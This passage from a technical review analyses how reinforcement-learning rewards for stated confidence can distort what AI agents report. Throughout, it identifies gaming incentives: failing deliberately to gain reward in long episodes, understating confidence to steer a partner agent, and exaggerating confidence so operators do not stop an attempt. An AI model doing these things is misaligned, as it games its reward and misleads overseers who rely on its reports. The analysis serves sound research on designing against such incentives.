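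The formula matches the agent's reports less closely in the first three steps, where it predicts 28% and the agent reports 19%. The agent seems to have learned roughly one level of confidence for the whole episode. Its average report is 19% in the early steps and 16% overall, even though its success rate is about 20% in the early steps and only 5% overall. Its good early calibration may therefore be partly luck, because the spread term happened to raise that level to about the early success rate.

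Balancing should distort reports much more. If a group's success rate is s, each success gets a weight of 0.5/s and each failure 0.5/(1 − s). In a large group, this multiplies the odds of the best report by (1 − s)/s. If the belief and the success rate are both 20%, the best report is

0.2·2.5 / (0.2·2.5 + 0.8·0.625) = 50%.

The spread term doesn't change this, since it also peaks at 50%. With groups of six, the best report is about 45%, because some groups have no successes to weight more heavily.

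In the experiment, however, the balanced reward produced an average early report of 18%, almost the same as without balancing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model trained on its own responses learns only from the confidence values it happens to state. That can't explain the 18% average, because the untrained agent already reported about 50% and training moved its reports away from that value.

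The long failures explain part of it. If the agent must give the same report at every step and only 5.7% of steps belong to successes, the best balanced report in the 20% example falls to about 30%. The test is also indirect, because the untrained agent never solved 90 of the 128 test tasks, while Hathidara chose training tasks that had both successes and failures.

The dispersion term pushes reports away from the group's average, m. Unless the term reaches its upper limit, the best report is

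m + (p − m)/0.6,

which puts it 1.67 times as far from the average as the belief. With an average of 20%, a belief of 30% becomes a report of 37%, and a belief of 10% becomes 3%. The runs with this term have the lowest calibration error over all steps but the highest among the trained agents in the first three, where they report about 10% and succeed about 20% of the time. The many late steps of failed attempts hide this underconfidence in the overall figure.

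The recorded WebShop data contain another outcome-dependent weight. Successes made up 7.2% of the 5,191 recorded steps but 35% of the 1,066 used for training, so Hathidara kept nearly all the successful steps and about one in seven of the others. This selection multiplies the odds of the best report by about seven, so an agent that believes its chance of success is 7% does best to report 35%, and one that believes it is 50% does best to report 87%.

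AUROC can't detect such a distortion, because it depends only on the order of the reports. Under the improper reward 1 − |q − Y|, an agent gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0% or 100%, unless its belief is exactly 50%. Yet on WebShop this reward gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for the Brier score. Hathidara concludes that having a confidence reward matters more than its form. That may be true for ranking steps, but the experiment doesn't show that it's true for getting honest probabilities.

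### Credit for one score or all later scores

Hathidara's live training gives each action credit for one confidence score. Without the spread term, the credit for a step is the RLCR reward plus a constant, so the training meets Tan and colleagues' condition against deliberate failure. The agent also gains nothing by stalling, because an action that prolongs the episode gets no credit for the extra scores. But the agent gets no credit for gathering evidence that would improve later reports either.

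The advantage for each report includes the final outcome, so the agent would also gain by exaggerating its confidence if an operator stopped attempts with low reported confidence during training. In these experiments, nobody acts on the reports, so the outcome only adds noise to the training updates for those reports.

Some algorithms instead credit each turn with later rewards as well as its own. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes MT-GRPO, which sums the normalized rewards from the current turn onward and adds the final outcome. If those rewards were Brier penalties, an agent could again increase its reward in long episodes by failing deliberately. Crediting each action with only one penalty removes that incentive.

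The method in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the episode's final reward to every response and divides the update by the number of turns. If a developer included confidence scores in that reward, the 50-step agent's best report in its first ten steps would again be 83% instead of 50%.

### Separate updates for the answer and the confidence

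A developer can avoid some of these problems by applying different rewards to different parts of the text. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of agents in which one passes its answer and confidence to the other. Each agent writes an answer, then a short analysis of how reliable the answer is. The code calculates the stated confidence from the relative probabilities the model assigns to two special tokens.

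Three updates train each agent:

- A reward for correctness changes only the text of the reasoning and answer.
- A reward of 1 − (q − Y)² changes only the reliability analysis.
- A logarithmic penalty changes the calculated probability directly, without relying on the model to sample a better number.

The answer gets no credit for a good confidence score, so the agent can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. The direct penalty also avoids the distortion caused by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. The other two updates still divide rewards this way.

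On questions that require several searches, the pair answered 59.0% correctly, compared with 47.5% for a pair trained without a confidence signal. The first pair's Brier penalty on the final answer was 0.195. Removing the direct penalty from training raised it to 0.309, while removing the reward for the analysis raised it only to 0.210, so the direct penalty contributed more to calibration.

The second agent searches more when the first agent's confidence is low. If both agents shared a reward for the final answer, the first might understate its confidence to make the second search more. Fan and colleagues avoid this by training the first agent on its own answers and then freezing it before the second begins. A developer who later trained them together would have to keep the shared reward out of the first agent's confidence update.

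Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, keep confidence separate from behaviour in another way, by training a separate predictor to estimate a robot's chance of success from its actions or internal signals. When each step's prediction is graded with a Brier score, the best prediction is the robot's *value function*, which here means its chance of success given what has happened so far. Reinforcement learning can estimate this by moving each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual outcome.

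This method produced lower Brier penalties than training every prediction directly on the final outcome. Using it to reward an agent's own reports would be risky, because an agent scored against its next report could repeat the same number until the last step. A separate predictor that learns from completed attempts cannot gain reward this way.

### Confidence in conversations

In a conversation, the model may give a new answer at every turn, so each report can have its own outcome. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models factual questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers. For one model with eight billion parameters, calibration error rose by 20, 14 and 10 percentage points on three sets of questions. The model changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. The study measured confidence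 as the average likelihood the model assigned to the words of its answer, not as a number it stated.

Their remedy, MTCal, trains a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. It groups the answers at each turn by their original confidence and trains the network to predict each group's accuracy. On one set of questions, this lowered the calibration error at the second turn from 26% to 2%, but the Brier penalty over both turns fell only from 0.222 to 0.200.

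MTCal averages its loss over the turns of each conversation, so answers in shorter conversations get more weight. This doesn't change the best estimate for a group of answers, because every answer in the group has the same target. If MTCal instead scored each answer against its own correctness, the weighting could bias the estimate when conversations end as soon as the model is right.

Agents can also be underconfident, so a designer can't assume that they always need to become less confident. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to predict whether its action will succeed, then gives the training update more weight if the prediction was wrong. On single-turn tasks, 34.1% of attempts were failures the model had expected to succeed, and only 2.7% were successes it had expected to fail. In multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, unexpected successes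 made up 13.8% to 34.5%, depending on the training method, and unexpected failures only 4% to 5%.

The method doesn't reward the prediction itself, but it can distort the choice of action. With the usual setting, attempts whose outcome the model predicted wrongly count double. Suppose two actions are equally likely to succeed, half the attempts in the group succeed, and the model predicts that only one of the actions will work. That action's failures then count double, as do the other action's successes. Training therefore favours the action predicted to fail, whose average advantage before normalization is 0.25, compared with −0.25 for the other.

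With the strongest weighting, a single measure of overconfidence can also mislead. In one set of runs, the model predicted failure almost every time. Only 2.5% of its few predicted successes turned out to be failures, the lowest rate for that training method.

### Confidence during and after long tasks

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to state their confidence at every step of long research tasks, without training them to do so. The AUROC of the stated confidence averaged 0.85 at the end of an attempt and about 0.60 halfway through. At the halfway point, the models' confidence averaged 77%, although only 31% of attempts succeeded.

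Li and colleagues think this happens because agents often abandon one line of search and start another, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant. The halfway reports were more informative in command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78, possibly because agents changed direction less often. But an operator can't know in advance when an attempt will end, and so can't tell when it is halfway through, so these figures don't show how well an alarm at a fixed step would work.

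If the operator needs a probability only after the run, the agent doesn't have to state one. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 features from each completed attempt, including the number of steps and how the likelihood of the agent's words changed. A simple statistical model estimates the chance of success from these features. On a benchmark of difficult expert questions, its calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for stated confidence. The AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so most of the gain came from correcting the overall level of confidence.

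The number of steps can't distort this estimate the way it distorts a reward, because each completed attempt counts once and the agent isn't rewarded for the result. But the estimate comes too late to stop a failing attempt. If a developer later used it as a training reward, the agent could learn to produce the features the model associates with success.

### Episode length has not been the treatment

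None of these studies trained agents under different step limits or stopping rules while keeping the confidence reward the same. Hathidara's ALFWorld agents always had 30 steps, and Li and colleagues allowed up to 80 tool calls per attempt. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sets different limits for different benchmarks but keeps the limit fixed within each one.

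Fan and colleagues come closest to studying the effect of uncertain length. They trained agents on two-part questions, then tested them on longer ones without retraining. The agents answered 38% of three-part questions and 20% of four-part questions correctly, with Brier penalties of 0.190 and 0.174. On the four-part questions, always reporting the true success rate of 20% would have given a lower penalty, 0.161. These results show that calibration can suffer when tasks get longer, but not how uncertain length changes what an agent learns to report.

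A direct experiment could use the 50-step task, rewarding one group of agents with the average score over the steps taken and another with the sum of the scores divided by 50. In each group, the experimenter would vary whether successes or failures end early. If agents learn the best reports, those trained on the average should report 83% when successes end early and 17% when failures do, while those trained on the sum divided by 50 should report 50% in both cases.
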